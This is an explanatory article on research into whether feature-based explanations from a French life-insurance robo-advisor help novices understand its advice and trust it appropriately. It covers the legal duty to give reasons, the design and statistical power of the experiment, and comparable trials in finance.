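# Whether explanations help non-experts take robo-advice: the studies of Winston Maxwell, Astrid Bertrand and James Eagan

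## What the law requires a robo-advisor to explain, and why that might not help

Robo-advisors are online services that ask clients about their situation and use an algorithm to recommend an investment. Some in France offer life insurance, and French law, following a European directive, requires anyone who recommends a life insurance contract to explain in writing why it suits the client. *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (2023), by Astrid Bertrand, James Eagan and Winston Maxwell of the engineering school Télécom Paris, reports an experiment on whether such explanations help people with little financial knowledge when the adviser is a program. The explanations improved neither understanding nor appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Conversational explanations raised users' trust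 in the robo-advisor, sometimes to their detriment.

Maxwell is a lawyer and, according to Télécom Paris, directs law and digital studies there. Eagan works in the school's design, interaction and visualisation group. Bertrand was a doctoral student at both the school and the ACPR, the French authority that supervises banks and insurers. Her thesis, supervised by Maxwell and the economist David Bounie, began with explainable AI for detecting money laundering, according to her Télécom Paris profile. The school and the ACPR had held joint seminars on AI and finance since November 2020, and the robo-advisor study came out of that partnership, with Bertrand working alongside the authority's fintech and innovation unit. The ACPR helped to test a duty that binds the firms it supervises, and it published the unfavourable result in its own review, in *La motivation du conseil par les robo-advisors*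 (2023).

### One client and two contracts

French life insurance (*assurance-vie*) is mainly a tax-favoured way to save. The client pays money into a contract, which holds it in two kinds of fund. The euro fund protects the capital and pays limited returns. Unit-linked funds (*unités de compte*) are riskier because their value rises and falls with the markets.

Suppose a 35-year-old with €10,000 to save and no experience of investing must choose between two contracts. One puts 80% of the money in the euro fund, and the other, which is riskier, puts in only 30%. If she needs the money in three years for a deposit on a flat, a bad year on the markets could leave the riskier contract worth much less than she paid in. If she won't touch it for twenty years, the safer contract will probably earn her much less. According to the ACPR, the law is meant to protect clients from investments that are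 too risky, or too low-yielding, for their situation and goals.

A robo-advisor asks a customer questions on a web page and immediately proposes a contract. Bertrand reported in *Towards Informed Decision-making*, an early presentation of the project, that the French services mostly did this with fixed rules. The ACPR notes that some use AI to tailor their advice more closely. Robo-advisors are still a small part of the market. Across Europe, complex products such as life insurance still rely heavily on face-to-face advice, according to the EU insurance supervisor's latest review, as reported in the newsletter *EIOPA flags AI gaps in insurance distribution*.

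The explanation at issue, which computer scientists call feature-based, links the recommendation to the client's own characteristics, such as age, goal or investment horizon. Our saver might learn that her twenty-year horizon raised the share of riskier funds and her lack of experience lowered it. But according to Télécom Paris's account of a seminar that Bertrand gave in March 2023, robo-advisors' explanations were often generic or evasive, because firms found it hard to generate reasons automatically in real time or because the tools were growing more complex.

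### The duty to give reasons

The European rule is Article 20 of the Insurance Distribution Directive (2016/97), reproduced in EIOPA's *Advice, and standards for sales where no advice is given*. Before any insurance contract is concluded, the distributor must set out the customer's demands and needs and provide objective, comprehensible information so that the customer can make an informed decision. Any contract it proposes must be consistent with those needs. A distributor that gives advice must also provide a personalised recommendation explaining why a particular product would best meet the customer's needs. Where life insurance has an investment element, the distributor must also make sure that the product suits the customer's financial situation, objectives and investment experience, according to EU Monitor's summary, *Directive 2016/97*.

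The directive let member states permit sales of simple products without advice. France declined that option, according to ACPR's *Principes du conseil en assurance* (2018), so every distributor has to recommend a contract consistent with the client's needs and give reasons. The directive also treats comparing several products as part of advice itself, but French law made it a separate service that distributors can choose whether to offer.

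These rules are in two articles of the Insurance Code. Article L. 521-4 covers insurance in general. For life insurance, Article L. 522-5 replaces its first two paragraphs, and French Business Law's *Article L522-5 of the French Insurance Code* gives the text in French and English. The intermediary or insurer must ask about the client's financial situation, investment objectives, knowledge and experience, then state in writing the client's needs and "the reasons justifying the appropriateness of the proposed contract". Another paragraph of L. 521-4 still applies to life insurance, as French Business Law's *Article L521-4 of the French Insurance Code* shows. It requires information to be presented in a form that is comprehensible, accurate and not misleading, so that clients can see how the contract fits their needs and make a "fully informed decision". Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell took such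 a decision as the purpose of explanations and tested them against it.

How much explanation does this come to? ACPR's *Recommandation 2013-R-01* (2019) distinguishes two levels of advice within L. 522-5. At the compulsory level, the authority's 2018 note accepts reasons that are brief and standardised, provided they set the client's main needs beside the contract's main characteristics, so that the client can easily see the fit. A bare reference to the general terms and conditions will not do. A distributor that also offers a personalised recommendation has to explain why, among several contracts or options, one is better suited to this client, particularly to her tolerance for risk and her capacity to bear losses. It must hand over a suitability statement as well. (The 2018 note adds a still more demanding service, in which the distributor bases its recommendation on an impartial analysis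 of the wider market.)

The robo-advisor must therefore tell our saver why the contract it offers is consistent with her needs. It has to explain why that contract is better than the other one only if it provides the optional service. A template that fills in her investment horizon and goal could meet the compulsory duty, but a paragraph identical for every client probably couldn't.

The rules have changed since the experiment, but their core remains. Ministère de l'Économie's *Arrêté du 12 juin 2024 améliorant l'exercice du devoir de conseil* (2024) changed how distributors must carry out the duty to advise on life insurance. Later that year, ACPR (2024) kept the distinction between compulsory advice and personalised recommendation. According to Matheson's *The Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), the Council endorsed the final text of a broader European reform in June 2026, but Parliament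 still had to vote on it. Among other things, the reform changes how firms assess whether a product suits a client, according to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*.

What is all this for? Bertrand (2023), in *Quel degré de contrôle*, the slides for her March seminar, found three aims underneath L. 522-5:

- clients should understand what the adviser is recommending;
- they should be able to calibrate their trust, relying on the advice as far as it deserves and no further;
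- distributors should answer for the advice they give.

Written explanations can help hold distributors to account even if clients never read them. They leave a record, which the ACPR expects firms to keep, and a supervisor can compare it with the client's answers. The other two aims, understanding and calibrated trust, depend on how the explanation affects the client, which an experiment with clients can test.

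### How an explanation should work, and where it can fail

Bertrand's slides divide the ideal case into four steps: the client understands the recommendation, understands the reasons for it, checks whether those reasons are relevant, and adjusts her trust accordingly. Next to the steps, the slides list cognitive biases, which are habits of thought that save effort but sometimes mislead. The example of the saver with two contracts suggests where each bias might mislead a client.

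She first has to understand that the program is proposing to put 30% of her money into the euro fund and that the other 70% could lose value. Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own judgement, can prevent this. Someone who has already decided to trust the program has little reason to work out what the percentages mean.

The customer then reads the grounds for the advice, for example that her long investment horizon raised the share of riskier funds. This explanation is clear enough, but people often believe they understand a mechanism better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. She may feel that she has followed the reasoning and still be unable to say why a long horizon should matter.

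Checking the grounds for the advice is the hardest part for a non-expert. She can notice if the program has her age wrong, but to notice that it has given her investment horizon too much weight, she needs some idea of how much risk suits twenty years of saving. A feature-based explanation doesn't supply one. It reports which characteristics counted, and that report can be accurate even when the advice is bad. Anchoring makes the problem worse, because she starts her thinking from the proposed 30%. So does confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that agrees with what one already believes, because the page gives her only reasons that support the proposal.

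Finally, clients may trust a robo-advisor too much or too little. Bertrand's list includes the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, such as authority and liking, and an explanation that sounds expert or friendly may win trust whatever its content. Algorithm aversion can make clients trust too little. *Believing or doubting*, by the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) in which participants chose between human and algorithmic forecasts of a song's success. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, they tended to prefer the human forecasts, even though these were wrong up to twice as often. A client who notices one odd sentence in an explanation might likewise reject sound advice. Beliefs can also persist after the basis for them is gone, so a client's first impression of the robo-advisor may last even after they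 learn that its reasons were poor.

This list shows what could go wrong, not that explanations fail, since in a given case the biases may be weak or cancel out. But Bertrand expected over-trust to be the main danger. In an early presentation of the project, she said that non-experts tend to trust an AI's recommendations too much and that explanations strengthen this trust. She also set a modest standard for success, which was that a client should at least be able to spot gross inconsistencies in the advice.

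### What the team's literature reviews had found

The expectation was based on earlier research, much of which the team had covered in two reviews of explainable AI (XAI). XAI refers to methods for making the output of AI systems understandable to people.

Bertrand, Rafik Belloum, Eagan and Maxwell published *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* in 2022. They started with 285 papers, selected 37 that revealed cognitive biases at work in XAI systems, and mapped the biases onto the explanation techniques in which they appear. Brand (2023), a doctoral student at the same school who summarised the review, counts 53 biases in it. The review sorts the ways these biases interact with explanations into four kinds.

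Biases affect the design of explanations. For instance, people treat explaining as a social exchange, so they tend to prefer tools they can interact with. Biases also distort user studies of explanations, because people's judgments are influenced by personal preferences, background knowledge and change blindness, the failure to notice that something on a screen has changed. Clients' reports that a legally required explanation helped them are therefore poor evidence that it did, so a test has to check what they understood and what they did.

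The remaining two kinds concern how explanations affect their readers. Some explanations reduce a bias, for example by reminding people who expect too much of an algorithm, before they use it, that its abilities are limited. Others make a bias worse, a point Brand draws mainly from work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on the tension between simply trusting an AI and making the effort to analyse its explanations. Users who avoid that effort may over-rely on an explanation, under-rely on it or misapply it.

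The review is limited as evidence about insurance clients. It maps what researchers have observed in many different settings, but does not estimate how often a bias occurs or how large its effect is. The figure of 53 also depends partly on the reviewers' interpretation, since they identified some biases in papers that did not name them. They did not regard every bias as a defect, and in many cases preferred to speak of heuristics, the ordinary shortcuts people use to explain things. The review does establish that we cannot assume an explanation is harmless.

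If people prefer explanations they can interact with, perhaps the remedy is to offer those. The team's other review took up that possibility. Bertrand, Viard and colleagues (2023), in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, examined 48 empirical studies in which people had tried out interactive explanations, and grouped the techniques by their role in the mental process of explaining:

- **Selective** explanations let users choose which information to see, for instance by opening the details of one factor.
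- **Mutable** explanations let them change something and watch the effect. Our saver could shorten her horizon from twenty years to three and see the proposed contract become safer.
- **Dialogic** explanations take the form of an exchange between user and system, as when she asks why the program proposes so little of the euro fund and gets a reply.

The robo-advisor experiment later borrowed two of these names. There, "dialogic" has a narrower sense: sentences laid out like a text-message conversation.

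The findings across the three classes were more encouraging than those on bias. Interactive explanations made systems seem more useful to their users and improved the joint performance of human and AI. They also took longer, which is a drawback for an online service whose clients may be in a hurry. The studies conflicted on mental effort and on overconfidence. Overconfidence matters most for a client deciding how far to trust a recommendation, and an average gain in performance does not rule it out, because a person can do better with a system's help over many tasks and still accept the one bad contract it proposes.

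## How Robex and the experiment were built

To test explanations, the team built a simplified robo-advisor called Robex, short for *robot-conseiller explicable* (explainable robo-advisor). The team first interviewed the ACPR staff who supervise life insurance. It then refined the program through interviews with six consumer protection experts and five novice users, according to the ACPR.

The supervisors and the novices wanted different things. Bertrand reported in her March 2023 slides that the supervisors thought more about risk. They found the existing tools already too complex, even for intermediaries. They also thought feature-based explanations suited the duty to give reasons, which concerns how the contract fits the client.

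The main issue for users was whether they could follow an explanation. They knew little about finance and did not feel very engaged. Someone who has never heard of a unit-linked fund learns little from being told that her investment horizon raised the share of such funds, and she may not be interested enough to read the explanation.

Researchers in explainable AI would expect this difference. *Bridging the Gap between Human-Computer Interaction and Machine-Learning on Explainable AI* (Albert, Bibal and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop in Namur in April 2022, where about thirty researchers discussed what different readers need. They thought accessibility matters particularly for lay users, while regulators and auditors have very specific requirements.

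Robex's explanations linked the client's characteristics to the proposed contract, as the supervisors' reading of the law required. They also defined important terms and described how the more complex answers affected the result, which should help people who know little about finance. Eleven interviews can reveal needs that a designer has overlooked, but they are too few to show how common those needs are among clients.

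### From the client's answers to a contract

Robex followed the usual steps of buying life insurance online, beginning with a questionnaire. In an early presentation of the project, Bertrand listed its eight inputs:

- the amount to invest;
- the share of the client's financial wealth that this amount represents;
- the goal of the investment;
- the investment horizon;
- aversion to risk;
- financial knowledge;
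- investment experience;
- age.

Robex used fixed rules to turn these answers into a level of risk. The team based the rules on discussions with ACPR supervisors and on documents the supervisors supplied. Each input had a risk score, which depended on coefficients attached to the questions. Robex then proposed one of five fictitious contracts with different degrees of risk.

Suppose our saver's €10,000 is half of her financial wealth and she wants to let it grow for twenty years. The table shows how her answers would be scored, using invented figures. Each answer gets between −2 and +2 points, negative if it favours a safer contract and positive if it favours a riskier one. The program multiplies each answer's points by the question's coefficient and adds up the results.

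| Question | Her answer | Points | Coefficient | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 20 years | +2 | 3 | +6 |
| Goal | Grow her savings | +1 | 2 | +2 |
| Age | 35 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| Aversion to risk | Medium | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Amount | €10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of her wealth | Half | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Knowledge | Little | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Experience | None | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| **Total** | | | | **+5** |

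Suppose that totals between +3 and +7 lead to the fourth of the five contracts. Robex would then propose putting 30% of her money in the euro fund. If she needed the money in three years, her horizon would count for −6 instead of +6, and her total would fall to −7. If totals between −7 and −3 lead to the second contract, Robex would instead propose putting 80% in the euro fund.

Because the rules are fixed, anyone who has the coefficients can calculate exactly how much each answer counted. With an opaque model, such as a large neural network, explanation methods usually have to estimate the influence of each input, and the estimate can be wrong. If clients misunderstood an opaque robo-advisor, the cause might be that the explanation was not faithful, meaning that it did not match what the model did. Robex largely avoids this problem. The ACPR notes that Robex produced its explanations with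 a technique from explainable AI, but the technique's results can be checked against exact values calculated from the rules. The experiment could therefore concentrate on whether an explanation is useful to the reader.

### One explanation in three formats

According to *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, the team built Robex using ecological interface design, an approach engineers developed for complex systems such as nuclear power plants and aircraft. The designer begins by analysing the system and its environment, rather than the user or a particular task, and then tries to make the important constraints and relationships visible. Operators who can see how one quantity affects another don't have to work it out in their heads, so they have more attention left for the decision. In a robo-advisor, the most important relationship is between the client's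 answers and the risk of the contract. Robex's charts displayed this relationship, which was probably the approach's main contribution.

The team produced the explanation in three formats, each mixing text and graphics to some degree. In the static graphical format, a chart linked the client's characteristics to the proposed level of risk. For our saver, the chart might show a long bar on the "riskier" side for her twenty-year horizon, shorter bars on the same side for her goal and age, and bars on the "safer" side for her lack of knowledge and experience.

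The mutable format was similar, but participants could change some of their needs, such as the amount or the goal, and see how the advice changed. If our saver switched her goal from growing her savings to buying a home, and that answer was worth −2 points, her goal would count for −4 instead of +2. Her total would drop from +5 to −1, and the program might propose the third contract. She would see how much her goal matters, which she could only infer from a static chart.

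The dialogic format, which Bertrand called conversational, presented the information in the chart as sentences that looked like text messages. One message might tell a user that her long investment horizon was the main reason for the higher level of risk, and another that her lack of experience had lowered it.

Albert and colleagues distinguish a model from the way a designer represents it, for instance as a set of rules, and from the way the result appears on the screen. The static and dialogic formats differ only in appearance, so if users trusted one more, the cause could not be better advice or fuller reasons. The mutable format also differs in content, because users who try out several goals see more information than the static chart contains.

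### The first plan: making clients curious

The experiment Bertrand described in her early presentation was quite different. It had 600 participants in three groups. One group would see no explanation, another would see a static one, and the third would see one designed to make them curious.

This was an attempt to address the lack of engagement. Other researchers had tried "cognitive forcing functions", which push people to think about an AI's suggestion, for example by making them decide for themselves before they see it. These functions make a system more effortful to use, and Bertrand wanted people to think about the explanation without having an unpleasant experience. In her method, the explanation would start from what the user already knew, use a question, a story or a provocation to point out something the user didn't know, and then supply the missing information.

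The program might remind our saver that she plans to leave her money alone for twenty years, and ask her what it would have proposed if she needed the money in three. After she had thought about it, the program would show her the safer contract and explain the difference. The planned interface did include alternative contracts and a counterfactual explanation, which tells users what would have led to a different recommendation.

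Bertrand also planned a pre-test with 32 ACPR supervisors. To measure curiosity, she planned to ask participants about it and count their clicks on links to further information, such as what a government bond is. In their review of interactive explanations, Bertrand and colleagues listed measuring curiosity and learning among the underexplored areas.

In the final experiment, the mutable and dialogic formats replaced the explanations designed to arouse curiosity. The sample was also smaller, with 64 people for each explanation format, whereas 600 participants divided equally into three groups would have meant 200 per group. Half of the people in each format received bad advice.

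### Good advice and bad advice

The team recruited 256 paid participants, most of them novices in finance, through Lucid, an online platform that supplies people for surveys. It divided them into eight groups of 32, one for each combination of explanation condition (none, static, mutable or dialogic) and Robex version (correct or incorrect).

The correct version used rules that the team had developed with experts to find the right level of risk for each participant. The incorrect version proposed a contract that was too risky or too cautious for the participant's needs and situation. Our saver might get the safest or the riskiest of the five contracts. "Correct" therefore means consistent with rules informed by the supervisors. That is a reasonable standard for an experiment about a legal duty, although another adviser might choose differently between two neighbouring contracts.

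The experiment needed both good and bad advice because acceptance alone is weak evidence that an explanation helps. For example, 20 of the 32 people in each group might accept the contract without an explanation. If an explanation raises that number to 26 for both good and bad advice, it has only made Robex more persuasive. If it raises acceptance to 26 for good advice but lowers it to 12 for bad advice, it has helped people tell the two apart, which appropriate reliance requires.

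The team made a second version of each explanation format to accompany the bad contracts, so people who received incorrect advice also received reasons for it, except in the group without explanations. How hard the bad advice was to spot depends on how those reasons related to the contract, which neither Bertrand's slides nor the ACPR's article describes. Suppose the program offered our saver the safest contract while the chart still showed that her long horizon pushed strongly towards more risk. She could notice the contradiction without knowing anything about investment. But if the chart presented her long horizon as a reason for caution, she would need to know that a long horizon is a reason to take more risk.

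According to Bertrand's slides, all participants, including those who got no explanation, saw descriptions and definitions alongside the proposal, whether the advice was correct or not. A person in the control group could therefore find out what a euro fund is, and lacked only an explanation of how her answers had led to the contract. The comparison isolates the effect of explaining that link, and doesn't test whether clients are better off with definitions than with no information.

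### What participants did, and what the team measured

Participants first answered screening questions, read an overview of the study and gave their consent. They then filled in Robex's questionnaire, which included questions about their goal, financial knowledge, appetite for risk, the amount they would invest and the assets they had already invested. After seeing a summary of their profile, they reached the recommendation page and decided whether the contract suited them. They could comment in their own words, and then answered test questions and completed rating scales. The team included attention checks and timers, which can help identify people who click through a paid survey without reading it.

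| Measure | What participants answered |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Whether or not the proposal seemed suited to their situation |
| Understanding of the recommendation | What share of the contract was in the euro fund; how risky the contract was, from 1 to 5; what is special about a euro fund |
| Understanding of the explanation | Which of their characteristics or goals counted most; how their existing share of risky investments affected the proposal; how their goal affected it |
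| Trust | Whether Robex acts in their best interest, wants to understand their needs, is competent, has the necessary expertise and does its job as an adviser very well; whether they would need a human adviser |
| Engagement | Whether they felt involved in choosing a contract, whether the site made them curious and whether the experience interested them |
| Mental load | Whether reading and understanding the proposal and its explanations was mentally demanding, and whether it took effort |

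The team used factual questions to test participants' understanding, and asked them how they felt to measure trust, engagement and mental load. It made this distinction because it had found earlier that people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effects. To show that she understood the recommendation, our saver would have to answer that 30% of the contract was in the euro fund, that its risk was 4 out of 5, and that a euro fund protects her capital. She could find these answers without knowing why Robex had chosen the contract for her.

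The questions on the explanation were about that choice and repeated the participant's own answers. For instance, a participant with no risky investments had to say how this 0% had affected the proposal. In our invented example, the saver's horizon was the factor that counted most.

Parts of the original plan remained in the final questionnaire. Bertrand had meant to compare trust in the robo-advisor with trust in a human one, and the questionnaire kept a statement about needing a human adviser. Of the six trust statements, it is the only one where agreement suggests less confidence in Robex rather than more. Curiosity, the main subject of the original project, was covered by one of the three statements on engagement. Bertrand had planned to measure mental load with the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, but the final version used only two statements.

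The team analysed the answers with a two-way analysis of variance, which separates the effect of the explanation format from the effect of correct or incorrect advice. It can also show whether one effect depends on the other. This matters for appropriate reliance because a useful explanation should make people more likely to accept good advice and less likely to accept bad advice. To compare pairs of groups, the team used Tukey's test, which allows for the few results that will look significant by chance when many comparisons are made.

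## What the experiment found, and how far other trials agree

None of Robex's three explanation formats reliably helped people understand the proposed contract, or accept good advice and reject bad. Bertrand said in her March 2023 slides that the explanations did not help all that much. The clearest effect was on trust, which rose when the explanation looked like a text-message conversation.

The slides give p-values as ranges. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Bertrand's charts also flag differences with p-values up to 0.07, so not every flagged difference meets that threshold.

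### Trust, acceptance and understanding

*Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* reports that the conversational format raised trust in Robex's recommendations generally, "sometimes to the users' detriment". The ACPR reported more specifically that the format wrongly increased trust in incorrect proposals. Both can be true, since a rise in trust that is unrelated to the quality of the advice harms users when the advice is bad. To show that the format raised trust only in bad advice, the team would have needed to find a significantly larger rise there than with good advice, and neither account reports one.

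People who trust Robex more won't necessarily accept its proposals more often. Our saver could think Robex is competent and still find its proposal too risky for her. The finding about dialogic explanations concerns participants' ratings of Robex, so it doesn't by itself show that more people would have taken a bad contract.

Bertrand suggested that trust rose because people are used to text messages and may treat a program that writes them as if it were a person. The charts were more concise, but some people found them hard to read. She thought the results qualified those of an earlier study by Szymanski and colleagues. In that study, people understood textual explanations better but found them less attractive, and a mixture of text and graphics worked best.

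Participants who received an unsuitable contract also knew less about it than those who received a suitable one, and they did not necessarily reject it. One guess that would explain both findings is that people assume a proposal matches what they asked for. Someone who wants safety and is offered the riskiest contract may think it is safe, get the question about risk wrong, and see no reason to refuse.

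The ACPR reports that less educated participants understood incorrect proposals less well and were more inclined to accept them. Only half the sample, 128 people, received incorrect advice, and dividing them by education leaves small groups. The team also could not assign education at random, so the pattern may partly reflect age, income or experience with financial products.

### How large a benefit the experiment could have missed

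When a study finds no significant improvement, the explanations may have had no effect, or the sample may have been too small to show one. The group sizes give a rough idea of how large a benefit the team could have detected.

If about half of a group of 32 accept the contract, the standard error of that acceptance rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or 8.8 percentage points. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of 12.5 points, so its 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 25 points either way.

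Appropriate reliance is harder to measure because it involves four groups. The question is whether an explanation widens the gap between acceptance of good advice and acceptance of bad advice:

change = (good − bad, with explanation) − (good − bad, without explanation)

Each of the four rates is uncertain, and the margin for the change is about 35 points.

| Comparison | People | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
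| Acceptance of bad advice: one format against none | 32 and 32 | ±25 points |
| Acceptance of all advice: one format against none | 64 and 64 | ±17 points |
| Gap between good and bad advice: one format against none | Four groups of 32 | ±35 points |
| Gap between good and bad advice: all three formats against none | 192 and 64 | ±28 points |

Suppose that without an explanation, 20 of 32 people accept the good contract and 20 of 32 accept the bad one. With an explanation, 23 accept the good contract and 17 accept the bad one. The explanation has opened a gap of 19 points between the two acceptance rates. That would be a worthwhile benefit from a sentence or a chart on a web page, but the experiment could easily have missed it. Tukey's test widens the margins of error further. The team would have needed about 385 people in each of the eight groups, or about 3,000 in all, to bring the margin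 of error for one format down to 10 points.

The experiment would probably have detected a very large benefit. If an explanation had led people to accept 80% of good contracts and 30% of bad ones, when they had previously accepted both equally often, the gap between the two rates would have grown by 50 percentage points. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that feature-based explanations turn novices into good judges of advice, but they don't rule out a modest improvement.

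The same arithmetic helps explain why an effect on trust was easier to find. The team could compare trust between 64 people who saw one format of explanation and 64 who saw none, and a score built from several ratings carries more information than a single yes or no. So the experiment doesn't establish that explanations affect trust more than they affect judgement. For understanding, a comparison between groups of that size has a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread, so it could also have missed a small gain.

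### What the questions measured

The explanations also didn't match the questions about the recommendation. They gave reasons for proposing a contract, while the questions tested recall of facts about it, which the control group had been given too. On this view, the explanations didn't improve the answers because they were not meant to teach those facts. Our saver could understand why a twenty-year horizon led to a riskier contract and still not remember that 30% was in the euro fund.

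But the law requires reasons so that clients can make an informed choice of contract, and a client who can recite the program's reasons but doesn't know that she could lose money has not made an informed choice. The product questions are therefore a fair test of whether reasons serve that purpose. The team asked separately about whether people took in the reasons, which the product questions measure poorly.

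One weakness of the acceptance measure is that participants only judged whether the contract seemed to suit them, with no money at stake and nothing to sign. People about to hand over €10,000 may read an explanation more carefully than people completing a paid survey, so the experiment may understate what explanations can do. But they could also read it less carefully, because they are in a hurry to finish or have already decided.

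### Real clients at a French robo-advisor

A later trial tested explanations on people investing their own money. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) report a randomised experiment on the website of a leading French robo-advisor, which they keep anonymous. They studied its life insurance contracts.

After a client completes the questionnaire, the platform recommends a risk profile from 2 to 10. Profile 2 puts 70% of the money in the euro fund, while profile 10 puts everything in shares. The client can keep the recommended profile or open a panel and choose another. Roughly half of the trial's clients saw a bar chart explaining the recommendation, and the others saw only the recommendation.

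Over 105 days, 3,856 people signed 4,645 contracts. Clients kept the recommended profile in 55.26% of the 2,291 contracts with an explanation and in 54.63% of the 2,354 without one (p = 0.666). The true effect probably lies between a fall of 2 points and a rise of 3.5, a far narrower range than in the Robex experiment. The chart didn't change how far clients moved from the recommendation either, or how often they opened the panel to look at alternatives.

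Other factors mattered much more than the explanations. Clients accepted profiles 2 to 6 between 80% and 90% of the time, but profile 9 less than 40% of the time. When they chose a different profile, it was riskier in 1,645 cases and safer in 448, and many chose the all-share portfolio. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues suspect that these clients arrived with a portfolio in mind, so that the recommendation was largely irrelevant to them, with or without an explanation. Phone users had about 37% higher odds of accepting than computer users, but the researchers didn't assign devices, so the phone itself may not be the cause.

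The trial gives a precise answer to a somewhat different question from Robex's, for three reasons.

Its charts showed averages for a risk profile. If our saver were assigned profile 9, she would see how clients with that profile typically score on investment horizon, likelihood of withdrawing money, attitude to risk and financial capacity. She could compare herself with them, but unlike Robex's explanations, the chart would not show her how her own answers had counted.

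The researchers also did not vary whether the advice was correct. A client who is advised to take profile 7 but chooses profile 10 may be making a mistake, or may know something about her finances that the questionnaire missed. Without a standard for good advice, we cannot tell whether a 55% acceptance rate is too high or too low.

They also observed only clients who signed. An explanation might have persuaded some doubtful clients to stay or led others to leave the site, and neither effect would appear in the acceptance rate among signers. The two groups signed similar numbers of contracts, which suggests that the chart had no large effect on who left, assuming the platform divided clients about evenly.

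The team did not preregister the study, meaning it did not publish its plan of analysis beforehand. This is less of a concern for a null result than it would be for a surprising positive one. The platform helped design the charts but had no control over the analysis.

### Credit decisions with errors to find

Unlike the field trial, an experiment published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, used decisions known to be right or wrong. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, showed 8,860 British adults five imaginary credit applications. An algorithm had decided two correctly and three incorrectly, and participants had to accept or challenge each decision. They earned money for correct answers.

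Every participant received some explanation. The control group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. A second group saw a feature-based explanation, which listed the factors the algorithm had used, their importance and the direction of their effect. The other two groups saw both kinds of information, and one of them also saw the exact decision rule.

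| | Data list (control) | Feature-based | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 points | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted over-reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted failure to use a relevant factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Named the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

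Feature-based explanations slightly helped people notice wrong data, such as a debt collection case the applicant never had. But they made people worse at noticing flaws in the algorithm's logic, such as when it rejected someone with an income of £280,000 because it ignored income. Similarly, our saver can notice a wrong age more easily than she can notice that the algorithm gives a factor the wrong weight.

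Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see the algorithm's logic check whether it followed that logic and stop asking whether the logic is sound. Adding the decision rule, which made the logic explicit, reduced detection of all three errors compared with the same explanation without the rule. The experiment was not designed to test this mechanism, so it remains a hypothesis.

The results also bear on the dispute about Robex's questions. With explanations, many more people could name the most important factor, but they judged the decisions less well and felt more confident in their judgments. If the Robex team had relied on questions about the reasons, it might have recorded a gain in understanding that did not improve the client's decision.

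The FCA experiment can't show whether a feature-based explanation is better or worse than none, because no group went without one. It compares one kind of information with another, presented in tables rather than charts or messages, and concerns a lender's decision about an imaginary applicant. All three errors were wrongful rejections, so a generally suspicious participant would have done well on them. Despite these limits, it is the stronger evidence that explaining an algorithm's factors can impair judgement, because the sample was large and participants had a reason to make an effort.

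### Following advice and judging it

Earlier evidence seemed more favourable to explanations. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), Ben David, Resheff and Tron had 449 Americans run an imaginary lemonade stand for two weeks of game time. Each day, participants decided how many cups to make and could then switch to the number an adviser recommended. At the end, they said what they would pay to keep the advice. Those whose algorithm gave no explanation offered an average of 1.005 game coins, each worth two cents, while those who had received an explanation offered 1.774.

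The effect was weakest, and only marginally significant (p = 0.057), for the feature-based explanation, which is the kind relevant to Robex. It was significant for a general statement about the algorithm's data (p = 0.015) and for a statement of its accuracy (p = 0.006). The feature-based version added only that the algorithm used the player's previous sales and market demand, without indicating how either had affected the number of cups.

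Explanations also made players less likely to abandon the algorithm after a mistake. On the seventh day it made a disastrous recommendation, and the next day its use fell by 41% among players without an explanation, but by only 16% among those with the feature-based explanation. Continuing to use the algorithm made sense in this game because it soon became accurate again. But the explanation could not have warned players about the bad day, because the same sentence accompanied good and bad recommendations.

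Ben David and colleagues measured uptake, which is how readily people use advice or pay for it. Appropriate reliance depends on which advice they use. If a robo-advisor is right three times in four, and clients accept 60% of its proposals without being able to tell which are good, they decide correctly 55% of the time. If a friendly explanation raises their acceptance to 80%, they decide correctly 65% of the time, even though they are no better at telling good advice from bad. In the Robex experiment, where half the advice was bad, the same explanation would have produced no improvement, because participants would have accepted an extra bad contract for every extra good one.

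Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate because people followed the AI more, but explanations did not help them tell its correct advice from its errors. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance and explanations added no further improvement.

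When an adviser's quality varies, getting more people to follow its advice can cost them money. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) let participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of them strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing that fund by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. A firm that tested only the first version would conclude that its chatbot helped clients invest.

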